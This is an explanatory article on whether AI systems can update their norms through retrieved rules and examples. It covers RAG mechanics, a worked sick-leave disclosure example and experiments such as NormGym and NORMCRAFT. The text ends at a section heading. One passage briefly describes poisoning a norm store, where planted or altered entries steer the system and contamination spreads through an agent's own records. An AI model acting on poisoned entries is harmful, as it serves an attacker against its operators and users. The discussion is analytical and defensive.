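# Updating an AI System's Norms with Examples Retrieved at Inference Time

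## What does it mean for an AI system to consult examples while it answers?

An AI system consults examples when a program searches a collection of texts for entries relevant to the current request and gives them to the language model that writes the answer. These entries are usually factual, such as passages from a manual, but they can also convey norms, which are standards of acceptable conduct for a group, an institution or a system. For instance, an employer might keep a file of past decisions about what its AI assistant may disclose about staff, and the assistant would use the most similar decisions to answer each new question. Developers usually instil norms by training the model until it tends to behave as they want. Looking up examples does not change the trained model, so it is unclear whether editing the file changes the norms the system follows or only some of its answers. It is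 also unclear whether outsiders can trace such an edit more easily than a change made by training.

### Weights and context

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes which token is likely to come next. It does this with a neural network, which consists of layers of connected nodes. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI written for policymakers, describes how developers set the weights in two stages. During pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training, which needs less computing power, then refines the model for use. The weights stay fixed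 when the model later answers people's questions.

Anything other than the weights that shapes a model's answer must come through the context, the text the model reads when producing the answer. The context consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and anything the surrounding software adds. It is limited in length and is lost at the end of a session unless a program saves it. Nonetheless, a few examples in the context can change what a model does without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

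*MUST-RAG* (2025), a paper on answering questions about music, gives the relation in one line. Write q for the request, c for the text that the software has retrieved, x₁ to xₙ for the tokens of the answer and θ for the weights. Then

p(x₁, …, xₙ | q, c) = ∏ p(xᵢ | q, c, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

The model computes the probability of each token in its answer from the request, the retrieved text and the tokens already written, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Retrieval changes the context c that the model reads, whereas training changes its parameters θ. Either change can lead the model to agree to a request it would otherwise refuse, and the answer alone does not show which change was responsible.

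The safety report also distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A searchable store of norms is part of the system, so two employers could rent the same model, attach different files of decisions to it and get different behavior.

### Fine-tuning, the usual way to instil norms

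Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by training it further, which adjusts its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to produce similar answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers by preference, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those rankings. They then train the original model so that answers the reward model scores highly become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

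Developers use written norms as raw material in this process. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a constitution that explains how it wants Claude to behave and why. Claude uses the document to generate training data: texts that help it learn the constitution, conversations to which the constitution might apply, responses in line with it and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes a mixture of documents about the constitution, chats that demonstrate good responses to difficult questions and a varied set of training environments. When the company trained Claude 4 in 2025, most of its alignment training still consisted of ordinary human-feedback data from chats. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly presents that company's published rules of behaviour as a target for training and evaluation.

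Such training leaves the model with a trained disposition, meaning what it tends to do because of its weights, before any software adds retrieved text. Papers often call this disposition parametric. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that developers build around models, points out that changing a single fact held in the weights requires retraining or some kind of patch, either of which can disturb other abilities. The weights are also hard to inspect, because what a model has learned is spread across billions of them. A norm held in the weights presumably has both problems. *Align on the Fly* (2023), an early proposal to keep rules outside the model, called this approach "externalized" alignment, in contrast to the "internalized" alignment that training produces.

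### Retrieval step by step

The standard way for an AI system to look things up is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) describes it as a combination of a retriever, which finds text, and a generator, the language model that writes an answer with that text in its context.

Before any user asks a question, a program passes each entry in the store through an embedding model, which converts the text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model gives similar texts similar embeddings. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for software developers, gives default lengths of 1,536 numbers for the company's smaller embedding model and 3,072 for its larger one. The program saves the embeddings in a vector store, a database built for searching them.

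When a request comes in, the same embedding model converts it too, and the retriever compares the result with the stored entries. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows:

sim(q, p) = E(q) · E(p) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(p)‖)

Here E(q) is the embedding of the request and E(p) is the embedding of an entry. You get the numerator by multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other and adding up the products. The denominator is the product of the two arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. The retriever sorts the entries by score and keeps the k highest, where k is set by the developer. Software then pastes those entries into the prompt beside the request, and the model writes its answer.

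*A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares more elaborate designs with a baseline of one query, k passages and one fixed prompt. A common refinement is to add a reranker. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) explains that this additional model reads the request and one candidate entry together, which lets it score the pair more precisely than comparing their separate embeddings would.

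### A toy example

Suppose an employer's AI assistant has four stored rulings. To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding in this example has only two numbers. The first is high for texts about personal details, and the second is high for texts about sickness. (The numbers in a real embedding rarely have such a clear meaning.) An employee types, "Why is Dana on sick leave? I want to send a suitable card." The embedding of this request is (0.8, 0.6).

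| Stored ruling | Embedding | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| A. An employee wanted a colleague's home address, to send flowers. Refused, with an offer to pass the flowers on. | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.936 |
| B. An employee wanted to know when a colleague would be on sick leave, to plan shifts. Answered, dates only. | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| C. An employee asked how many days of sick leave the company allows. Answered from the handbook. | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |
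| D. An employee asked where to get a flu vaccination. Answered. | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

Every arrow here has length 1, as OpenAI's embeddings do, so the denominator is 1. The sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 for ruling B and 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.936 for ruling A.

With k = 2, the retriever fetches rulings B and A, which reached opposite outcomes. Cosine similarity measured what the texts were about, not the consideration that decided each case. If the model copies the outcome of the nearest ruling, B, it will disclose Dana's illness. If it gives weight to the words "dates only" and treats a diagnosis as at least as private as an address, it will decline and perhaps offer to pass on the card. With k = 1, the prompt would have contained only B, and with k = 3, it would have contained B, A, and an irrelevant ruling on leave allowances.

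Suppose the employer now decides that the assistant may give the reason for an absence if the absent person has agreed. A manager writes ruling E on such a case, and its embedding is (0.8, 0.6), so its similarity to the question about Dana is 1. The next time someone asks about Dana, the assistant answers with E and B in its prompt. This change required no retraining, and deleting E would reverse it. But E has also pushed A out of the top two, even though nobody edited A, so the prompt no longer contains an example of a refusal.

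### What a store holds and who fills it

Some stores hold rules, which are norms stated in general terms. The store in *Align on the Fly* contained 957,778 rules. Nearly all came from Chinese laws and regulations, and the rest came from school textbooks on morality, professional codes and annotated social situations. One rule, from the code of the financial firm S&P Global, required staff to consider whether accepting a gift might suggest improper influence on business decisions.

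Text written for people often needs rework before a retriever and a model can use it well. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a language model turns each normative statement into a record with a condition, an action and the verbatim source text. The condition must be checkable from the task itself and specify when the rule applies, as in "the user asks why another person is absent", rather than just name a topic such as "sick leave". The action must be a concrete operation, not a vague aim such as "ensure quality".

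An exemplar is a concrete example, typically a request paired with a good response. It need not state a norm, so the model has to infer the standard from the example. Developers can put the same few exemplars in every prompt or have software retrieve the ones most similar to each request. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a paper on cultural norms, compares several approaches. In one, the model receives three handwritten pairs of inputs and responses. In another, the researchers fine-tune the model on responses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote with the relevant norm in view. They leave the norm out of the training inputs, and the fine-tuned model then answers without any norm in its prompt. In a third, a separate model writes norms for the scenario, and the responding model receives them as text while its weights stay frozen.

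A ruling is an example that records a decision on a particular case, with or without the reasons. It becomes a precedent when someone uses it to decide a later case. As in law, it may bind the later decision or only serve as an illustration. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025), which concerns safety filters for images, describes a database of precedents that developers can use to fine-tune a model or that software can retrieve from when it makes a decision. The same collection can therefore put a norm in the model's weights or in its context, depending on how it is used.

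Entries may also come from a developer or from a community. *Align on the Fly* takes the first approach, compiling entries from official databases and published codes. In the second, the entries are records of how a community's members already talk. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes two designs for an AI newcomer that has only transcripts of other agents' conversations to go by. In the "direct edit" design, a model revises the newcomer's response until it fits the transcripts, much as one might imitate a writing style, and nobody states the rule. In the "infer and edit" design, the model first infers the criteria that the established agents apply and then revises the response to meet them. The inferred criteria may be wrong, but a person can read and dispute them.

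An agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks, usually with software tools) can also fill a store with records of its own work. Zhou and colleagues list decision points, tool calls, failures, outcomes and reflections as the contents of these records. When a similar task comes up, the agent can retrieve them as "concrete precedents". That term overstates their authority, because a log of what an agent did is not a judgment that it was right to do so. If nobody reviews the entries, a bad habit can become a precedent.

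### Claimed attractions and doubts

Advocates of external stores expect them to be quick to change, readable and reversible. *Align on the Fly* rates updating values as "easy" with its own method and "hard" with three training-based methods. Zhou and colleagues add that a store can record the origin and successive versions of each entry, so that an organisation can inspect an entry, approve it or roll it back. They also say that constraints outside the model are enforced deterministically, whereas fine-tuning only makes good behaviour more probable. That seems right for software that blocks a forbidden action whatever the model outputs. But a ruling in the prompt, like everything else in the context, affects the answer only through the model's weights, and whether models act on retrieved norms has to be tested by experiment.

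This process could fail at several points. The retriever may distract the model with the wrong records or miss the right one, in which case the system behaves as if that record did not exist. In a long prompt, the model may also give little attention to an entry in the middle. Even a well-chosen ruling may have no effect if training has disposed the model to act otherwise, or it may have the wrong effect, as when a model treats ruling B as general permission to discuss sick colleagues. It is also an open question whether past cases guide a model better than written rules do, and whether either can match fine-tuning.

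Anyone with access can read ruling B and confirm that it was in the prompt, but this does not prove that it decided the answer. A store that its owner can change in a minute may also be just as easy for an attacker to change. Poisoning means planting or altering entries so that the system later behaves as the attacker wants. The damage could spread in an agent that learns from its own records. Zhou and colleagues describe a poisoned entry that produces a flawed procedure, and records from that procedure then contaminate the store further.

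## What would count as updating a norm rather than changing an answer?

When the employer in the toy example added ruling E, the prompt for the question about Dana changed, and the assistant's answer might change too. One changed answer is weak evidence of a changed norm, because the assistant may have copied the outcome of ruling E since the two requests were nearly identical, and it may handle every other question about absences as before. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that others can observe. Such a classification covers cases that nobody has met yet, so a test for a new norm has to include cases other than the one in the ruling.

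### Four tests

The new standard should also apply to cases that look different from the ruling but fall under it. Ruling E allows the assistant to give the reason for an absence if the absent person has agreed. Suppose Omar has agreed that clients may know he is on paternity leave, and a colleague asks the assistant to write his out-of-office message. The colleague doesn't mention illness or ask a question about Omar, but the ruling still applies. If Omar hasn't agreed, the message should say only when he will be back. The retriever could fail to return the ruling, or the model could fail to apply it.

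The system should also ignore incidental features of the example. If the answer recorded in ruling E opens with a cheerful greeting and concerns a broken wrist, the assistant should not start greeting everyone cheerfully or limit the permission to injuries. An assistant that copies everything can give the right answer by accident, but it will go wrong when a case has the relevant fact without the incidental ones, or the incidental ones without the relevant fact.

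A norm should not give way just because a user pushes against it. If an employee writes, "Dana is my best friend, she would never mind," the assistant should still decline, because the employee is guessing about Dana's consent. If Dana then confirms that she agrees, the answer should change, because ruling E makes consent the condition.

Finally, the norm should persist until someone deletes the entry, and then end. It should hold in later sessions, for other employees, and after the employer adds other rulings. Ruling A, on the home address, failed this test when ruling E displaced it from the prompt.

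Updating a norm is a matter of degree, because a system can pass some of these tests and fail others, or pass all of them in most cases but not every case.

### Does the norm belong to the model or to the whole system?

If the employer disconnects the store, the model immediately returns to its trained disposition. The model's own norms therefore never changed, and the store only supplied inputs to which its existing dispositions responded. But employees deal with the assistant as a whole, and the assistant now sorts requests differently, so a norm of the assistant may still have changed.

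In *Reading the Room*, for instance, a separate model could revise the newcomer's messages. The group would then have received a compliant message even if the newcomer's own model had learned nothing. Here the norm-following was a property of the two models and the transcripts combined.

When a system retrieves rulings, changing the model, the store or the retrieval method can change its norm. A different model may interpret "agreed" more loosely. A smaller k may drop the only refusal from the prompt even if the store stays the same. An employer that wants to state which norms its assistant follows would have to specify all three.

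A drawback of locating the norm in the system is that a safety test of the model alone provides little evidence about the norms of a system built on it, and a copy of the weights without the store doesn't include any of the employer's rulings. One could also object that if adding text to the context can update a norm, then every prompt seems to be a norm update, and the term means nothing.

Most prompts fail the tests, however. "Answer in French" changes the output, but the user can withdraw it in the next message, and it normally ends with the session. "Keep your answers short" may affect the answers to many different questions within one conversation, but it affects nobody else. A standing instruction that a developer places in every prompt, such as "never disclose salaries", updates the system's norms if the system applies it to unfamiliar requests, follows it under pressure and keeps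 following it until the developer removes it. That seems right, because an office that adopts a new rule has changed its norms even though nobody's character has changed. Some cases will still be borderline, such as a personal preference that an assistant saves and applies to one user for months.

### How examples can shift behaviour while the weights stay fixed

One influential account treats in-context learning as inference about which task, or which norm, is in force. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that pre-training documents tend to be coherent over long stretches. To predict the next words of a document, a model must infer what kind of document it is. Given a prompt with several examples, the model can use the same ability to infer what they have in common. The weights do not change, but they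 already encode many possible tasks, and the examples make some of these more probable.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Let N be the hypothesis that a certain norm is in force. Then

P(N | examples) / P(not N | examples) = [P(N) / P(not N)] × [P(examples | N) / P(examples | not N)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which training sets. The second is how many times as probable the examples are if the norm is in force as if it is not. Suppose the prior probability is 0.1, so the prior odds are 1 to 9, and each retrieved example has a probability of 0.8 if the norm is in force and 0.2 if it is not. Each example then multiplies the odds by four. One example raises the odds to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. Two raise them to 16 to 9, a probability of 0.64, and three to 64 to 9, a probability of about 0.88.

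An example with the opposite outcome would have a probability of 0.2 under the norm and 0.8 otherwise, so it would cancel one of the others. The assistant whose prompt contained rulings A and B is in this position. The multiplication also assumes that the examples are independent evidence. Retrieved rulings often aren't independent, because the retriever picks them for being alike. Three near-copies of one decision should count for less than three separate decisions.

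Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version of this account on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They filled its context with up to 128 question-and-answer pairs in which the assistant answered as a particular character would, for example a psychopathic or a narcissistic one. They then measured the probability that the model's next answer would fit that character. Evidence accumulated more slowly than simple multiplication implies, and they fitted the formula

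log odds = b + γ · n^(1 − α)

where b is the logarithm of the prior odds, γ is the weight of the first example, n is the number of examples and α sets how steeply later examples lose weight. The table applies this to the numbers above, with α = 0.5 chosen for illustration. It also gives the chance that the next answer conforms to the norm, which is lower than the probability of the norm once that is high, because even under the norm only 80 percent of answers conform.

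| Examples in the prompt | Probability that the norm is in force | Chance that the next answer conforms | Probability of the norm if later examples count for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

With this discount, it takes nine examples rather than three to reach 0.88.

The fitted formula's predictions of the model's probabilities on held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual values. As examples accumulated, behaviour changed little at first, then abruptly, and then levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues could also predict roughly how many examples it would take for the new behaviour to become more likely than the old one. If retrieved rulings work the same way, adding or removing a single ruling near that threshold could reverse a decision. But the evidence comes from small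 models answering mostly yes-or-no questions, and the formula fits averages over many prompts better than it fits individual answers.

The account also makes sense of two of the tests. Retrieved examples supply evidence without changing the prior set by training, so the old behaviour should return when the examples are removed. The model should also need more examples to follow a norm that training has made very improbable, which is a problem when a ruling contradicts that training.

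### Where the account is disputed

The main challenge came from *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024). Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and must predict the next one. If it first invents results for more patients and adds them to its context, its prediction should stay the same on average, because the invented results carry no new information. Any Bayesian learner meets this condition when the order of the data doesn't matter. On simple synthetic data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it in some settings, and the researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

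Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail such checks. Changing the order of the same examples can change a model's prediction, which should not happen in exact Bayesian inference. They argue that the size of the error matters more than its existence. After 256 examples of a random sequence of zeros and ones, two Qwen2.5 models predicted only 0.020 and 0.011 bits worse than an ideal Bayesian predictor. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. These results offer little reassurance about a system that retrieves only two or three rulings and answers once, so its operator would do well to check whether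 reordering the rulings changes the decision.

Examples in the context may also work through more than one mechanism. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained very small networks on sequences generated by random rules. When the training data contained few rules, a network memorised them and used the context to identify which one applied, but it failed on rules outside that data. When the data contained many rules, the network learned to estimate an unfamiliar rule from the context. The two abilities used different internal circuits, and identifying a known rule required a shorter sequence. If large models are similar, a ruling on medical privacy might take effect after one or two examples because the training data contains many such standards, whereas an arbitrary house rule would need more.

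Hill et al. (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, list other accounts, including that the network performs a hidden form of optimisation or selects among algorithms it has learned. They consider the theory unsettled. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adds that Xie and colleagues' result holds under specific assumptions and does not prove that ordinary natural-language prompts trigger Bayesian inference. The worked numbers are best read as showing what affects the outcome: the prior, how clearly each example points to the norm, and how many examples there are.

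### A debate club with hidden rules

Two experiments on reach and selectivity, both from the autumn of 2026, bear on whether models infer norms from examples or merely copy the examples. Neither includes a user who argues against the norm or an operator who revises it.

*Reading the Room*, published in October, placed a newcomer in a small community of AI agents that debated difficult exam questions. The community enforced a norm without telling the newcomer what it was. The study used 48 norms, which were made arbitrary so that a model could not know them from training. Some came from a benchmark of simple writing instructions, such as including a smiley face or writing exactly three paragraphs. Others used invented words, such as replacing "therefore" with "plok". If the newcomer's message complied, the two established agents shared their reasoning. Otherwise they replied "No response."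 The newcomer had a strong incentive to learn the norm, because seeing the others' reasoning improved its exam answers. It mostly watched the early debates and took part increasingly often over the 50 questions.

In the simplest version, the newcomer's prompt included a record of the last ten debates, with examples of correct conduct. This memory-only approach is close to a bare store of exemplars. Accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30 percent, far lower than in a control group whose agents shared their reasoning unconditionally. The approach also failed with a frontier model, Claude Sonnet.

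The researchers then added a "normative module", which works out the norm and edits the newcomer's message to fit it. Besides the direct-edit and infer-and-edit designs, they tested a contrastive module, which compared messages the community had accepted with those it had refused, and a "theory of mind" module, which kept notes on what each established agent seemed to believe the norm was. All four designs could help considerably, but the results depended heavily on the model inside the module. Averaged over designs and norms, Gemma 4 31B produced compliant messages 68.5 percent of the time, against about 35 percent for Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano. The infer-and-edit design achieved 63 percent with Gemma and only 6 percent with Qwen.

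The type of norm mattered too. Modules did best on norms that called for one small insertion, averaging 61 percent, and worst on exact counts, at 17 percent. Some differences are hard to explain by difficulty. With Qwen in the direct-edit module, messages began with the invented word "gramblix" 62 percent of the time when the norm required it, but with the equally meaningless "zorbax" less than 2 percent of the time when the norm required that instead. A system that had learned the general idea of a required opening word should not differ so much between the two.

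To test selectivity, the researchers gave individual agents habits that the community did not enforce, such as always including a star. The modules that followed the true norm best also copied the most habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The modules designed to attend to refusals did somewhat better. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's written description required every response to contain a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

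Copying everything may be sensible when a refusal comes without an explanation and adding an extra star does no harm. To give copying a drawback, the researchers limited responses to 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the established agents long-winded habits such as opening with a sonnet. Children in comparable experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback. In this experiment, both exam accuracy and norm-following fell steeply, by over half for the modules that used Gemma 4 31B. The drop was largest for the modules that had copied most before, so the researchers infer that the copying continued.

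These results may understate how well a store of rulings would work. The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a very small model by 2026 standards, although larger models did the inferring and editing. The norms also had no purpose that a model could reason from, whereas a workplace ruling usually has a recognisable purpose and may state its reasons. On the other hand, most of the norms were much simpler than "give the reason for an absence only with consent", and a computer could check them mechanically.

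### The same question with stronger models

Li and colleagues tested newer models on a task that measures reach more directly. In *NormGym*, a newcomer moves around a simulated café on a grid while pursuing its own goals. The other agents follow one of 50 hidden norms, such as leaving only by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns, and a red cross marks anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps, the researchers freeze the model's written statement of the norm and place it in the prompt for new episodes, some in the café and some in a different setting such as a bank or a library. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route to the goal breaks the norm.

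Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, completed its task without a violation in 55.3 percent of the café episodes and 51.3 percent of the episodes set elsewhere. It therefore applied what it had learned almost as well in new settings, but had difficulty learning the norm in the first place. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0 percent of café episodes when it had to infer the norm and in 90.7 percent when the researchers stated it. This is a reason for someone filling a store to write the standard down rather than leave the model to infer it from examples, at least when the standard is arbitrary and easy to state.

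The stronger models were also more selective than the earlier results suggest. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model kept its perfect record on six of them and never mistook the habit for the norm. On one of the other two, it took the agents' habitual pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the forbidden door. Indiscriminate copying therefore does not appear to be inevitable, although the test covers only norms that the model had already mastered, and the red cross is a clearer signal than a bare refusal. The written statements were less selective than the behaviour. In Opus 5's final statements, 43 percent of the separate rules were additions with no basis in the true norm.

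Models learned most from their own violations, less from those of others, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol held a false belief about how close it could stand to members of another group. Other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this belief, but the model revised it only after it was penalized itself. A store that contains only exemplary answers offers the kind of evidence these models used least. Models may learn a norm better from rulings that record what was refused, and why, than from a larger number of good examples.

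## Do models act on the rules they retrieve?

A rule in the prompt usually changes what a model does, but not reliably, and much depends on whether the model recognises that the rule applies. In the café experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded roughly twice as often when the researchers stated the norm as when it had to infer the norm. A store of written rules should offer the same help if the retriever finds the right rule and the model recognises that the rule covers the request and follows it.

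### An early test on Chinese law and morality

*Align on the Fly* tested this in 2023 on 15 language models that are now old. The researchers gave each model five multiple-choice tests, with and without retrieval from the store of 957,778 rules. One test contained 1,706 questions from China's national judicial examination, and another contained 411 law questions that GPT-4 had written from randomly chosen rules in the store. The other three covered school lessons on morality, professional codes, and whether someone's behaviour in an everyday scene was expected, acceptable or unexpected. For GPT-4's questions, the researchers also tried an "oracle" condition, in which they skipped the retriever and gave the model the exact rules behind each question.

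| Model | Judicial exam, without → with retrieval | Generated law questions, without → with retrieval | Generated law questions, exact rules supplied | Everyday social norms, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.21 → 62.25 | 84.43 → 94.65 | 97.81 | 56.10 → 56.55 |
| XuanYuan-70B | 65.42 → 70.22 | 84.67 → 94.16 | 95.38 | 53.35 → 49.80 |
| Llama2-Chat-70B | 35.11 → 39.10 | 67.64 → 81.02 | 88.56 | 38.50 → 49.85 |
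| Llama2-Chat-13B | 30.30 → 35.99 | 68.13 → 77.86 | 81.02 | 35.50 → 47.20 |
| Llama2-Chat-7B | 31.48 → 28.37 | 60.58 → 63.02 | 64.48 | 34.35 → 39.15 |

*Accuracy in percent, for five of the 15 models.*

Retrieval raised accuracy in 65 of the 75 model-test pairs. Most of the losses were small and occurred in weaker models, but XuanYuan-70B, one of the three strongest, lost 3.55 points on social norms. On that same test, GPT-4 gained almost nothing, while Llama2-Chat-13B gained 11.7 points.

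The oracle condition helps to separate retrieval errors from errors in applying the rules. GPT-4 answered 347 of the 411 generated law questions correctly on its own, 389 with retrieved rules and 402 with the exact ones. Imperfect retrieval therefore accounts for roughly 13 of the 22 errors GPT-4 made with retrieved rules, because the retriever had either missed the rule or surrounded it with distracting ones. Better retrieval could not have fixed the other nine, in which GPT-4 misapplied a rule it had been given or the question itself was faulty. Llama2-Chat-7B had far more room to improve but gained less than four points even with the exact rules, so its main difficulty was applying them.

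Retrieving more text did not make up for poor search. ChatGLM3-6B, another small model, scored 84.18 percent on the generated law questions with the researchers' standard limit on retrieved text, and 82.48 percent when they raised the limit by half. The entries added by the higher limit are the least similar to the question and presumably the most distracting.

The test also made retrieval easier. Every generated question had an answer somewhere in the store, and the software searched only the part of the store that matched the test, such as the school textbooks for the questions on school morality. An employer's assistant, however, receives messages with no label showing which part of the rulebook they concern.

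### Why exam accuracy is weak evidence about conduct

A legal exam question makes it clear that a legal rule applies. When a colleague asks for an out-of-office message for Omar, the assistant has to notice unprompted that the reason for his absence may be private. An exam also includes no pressure to break the rule, such as a user who badly wants the information. A high score therefore shows that a model can read a rule and pick the matching answer, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would follow the rule while busy with another task.

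In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) tested whether retrieval improves both a model's cultural knowledge and the stories it writes. When Gemini 1.5 Flash could search the web before answering, its accuracy rose on two multiple-choice tests of cultural knowledge, one of them about whether a character's behaviour is socially acceptable in a given country. The researchers then turned ten of the questions into requests for stories set in each of ten countries, and asked nine people from each country to rate how culturally informed the stories were. Neither web search nor a purpose-built store of cultural facts had a detectable effect on the ratings (p = 0.83).

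This had some mundane causes. With web search, the model sometimes summarised its subject instead of telling a story, and the raters marked it down. In the multiple-choice tests, the purpose-built store often supplied text about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse. Writing a story about polite dinner guests is also not the same as behaving politely. Still, the result is a reason not to treat gains on multiple-choice tests as evidence of better behaviour in open-ended work.

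### Having a norm and recognising that it applies

*NORMCRAFT*, from November 2026, tested open-ended advice with much newer models. It fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, to write down the norms relevant to a situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,290 scenes based on 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions. In some scenes the person followed the norm, in some they broke it, and in some they had not yet acted. The correct output was always the underlying norm, so the model had to learn to distinguish what people did from what others expected of them. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, then answered the user with the generated norms in its prompt.

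The main test was SafeWorld, a set of 483 questions about situations in different cultures, each with a reference norm that a good answer should reflect. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, listed the normative claims in each answer and compared them with the reference. Coverage is the share of answers with at least one matching claim. Faithfulness is the average share of an answer's claims that match:

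faithfulness = (1/N) Σ mᵢ / max(nᵢ, 1)

where N is the number of answers, nᵢ the number of claims in answer i and mᵢ the number of those that match. An answer that makes four claims, one of them matching, counts as covered and contributes 0.25 to faithfulness.

For the retrieval condition, the researchers turned the generator's training data into a store of 2,016 norm statements. The retriever fetched the top three for each question, using either keywords or embeddings.

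| What Qwen3.5-4B received | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| Three norms retrieved by keywords | 50.9 | 30.8 |
| Three norms retrieved by embeddings | 49.1 | 27.8 |
| Three worked examples of good answers | 58.6 | 35.5 |
| No extra text, but fine-tuning on good answers | 58.8 | 39.1 |
| Norms from an untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 72.7 | 43.4 |
| Norms from an untrained Qwen3.5-9B that saw three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 |
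| Norms from the trained Qwen3.5-9B | 76.8 | 53.2 |

*Percent, on SafeWorld.*

The model did slightly worse with retrieved norms than without them. The drop was much larger on CultureBank, a second set of 1,885 requests for cultural advice, where coverage fell from 81.3 percent to 50.1 percent with embeddings and 45.3 percent with keywords. These results are not a fair test of a well-stocked store, because the entries came from 610 norms chosen for training and the test questions came from other collections. The store probably had no suitable entry for many of the questions. A retriever that always returns three entries will then return three irrelevant ones, so it needs a way to return nothing.

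Coverage rose by 20 points without any store when an untrained Qwen3.5-9B wrote out the relevant norms before an untrained Qwen3.5-4B answered. The gain did not require a larger model, since coverage reached 75.4 percent when the 4B model listed the norms itself before answering. The 4B model evidently had many of these norms in its weights already but did not apply them until prompted to list them. A general instruction to reason before answering raised coverage only to 57.6 percent, so most of the benefit came from asking about norms in particular.

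This somewhat overstates what the model can recognise unaided. For 291 of the 483 questions, the generator's instructions stated that the behaviour violated a norm, so the generator only had to identify which one, whereas an assistant in an office gets no such hint. Even so, the experiment shows that a norm can be available, in the weights or in the store, without the model treating it as relevant to the request.

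Training the generator added less than a reader might expect from the headline figure. With the 9B model, it raised coverage by 4.1 points and faithfulness by 9.8. With the 4B model, it raised faithfulness but lowered coverage by 2.3 points. Without special training, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 84.3 percent coverage as the generator, but its faithfulness was lower, at 49.4 percent.

A small human evaluation gave similar results. Two people scored answers to 50 of the SafeWorld questions without knowing which method had produced them. They put coverage at 51 percent for the unaided model, 55 percent for the fine-tuned one, 73 percent with the trained generator and 75 percent with the untrained generator that had seen three examples. Fifty questions are too few to distinguish the last two, since the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 14 points in favour of the examples to 10 points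 in favour of training. Three examples in a prompt may therefore work as well as fine-tuning for teaching a model to state relevant norms.

The comparison with fine-tuning the answering model is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. The fine-tuned model was trained on Claude's answers to the 1,290 scenes used to train the generator. It beat the unaided model on SafeWorld, and on CultureBank it had the highest faithfulness of any method, at 34.9 percent against 28.1 percent with the trained generator. But its accuracy on a multiple-choice social studies test fell from 94.0 to 83.5 percent, mainly because it now tended to write long answers and no longer kept to the required format. Putting norms in the prompt did not have this side effect. The researchers used the same training recipe throughout without tuning it for this model, so better fine-tuning might have closed some of the gap.

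The trained generator raised coverage on SafeWorld for all 14 answering models, by 13.5 to 36.4 points. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models gained less. The largest, Qwen3.5-27B, already reached 65.4 percent unaided, so stronger models may need less prompting to address norms. Coverage is a lenient measure of conduct because advice counts if it mentions the right norm once, even if it then recommends breaking that norm.

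### A store of other people's values

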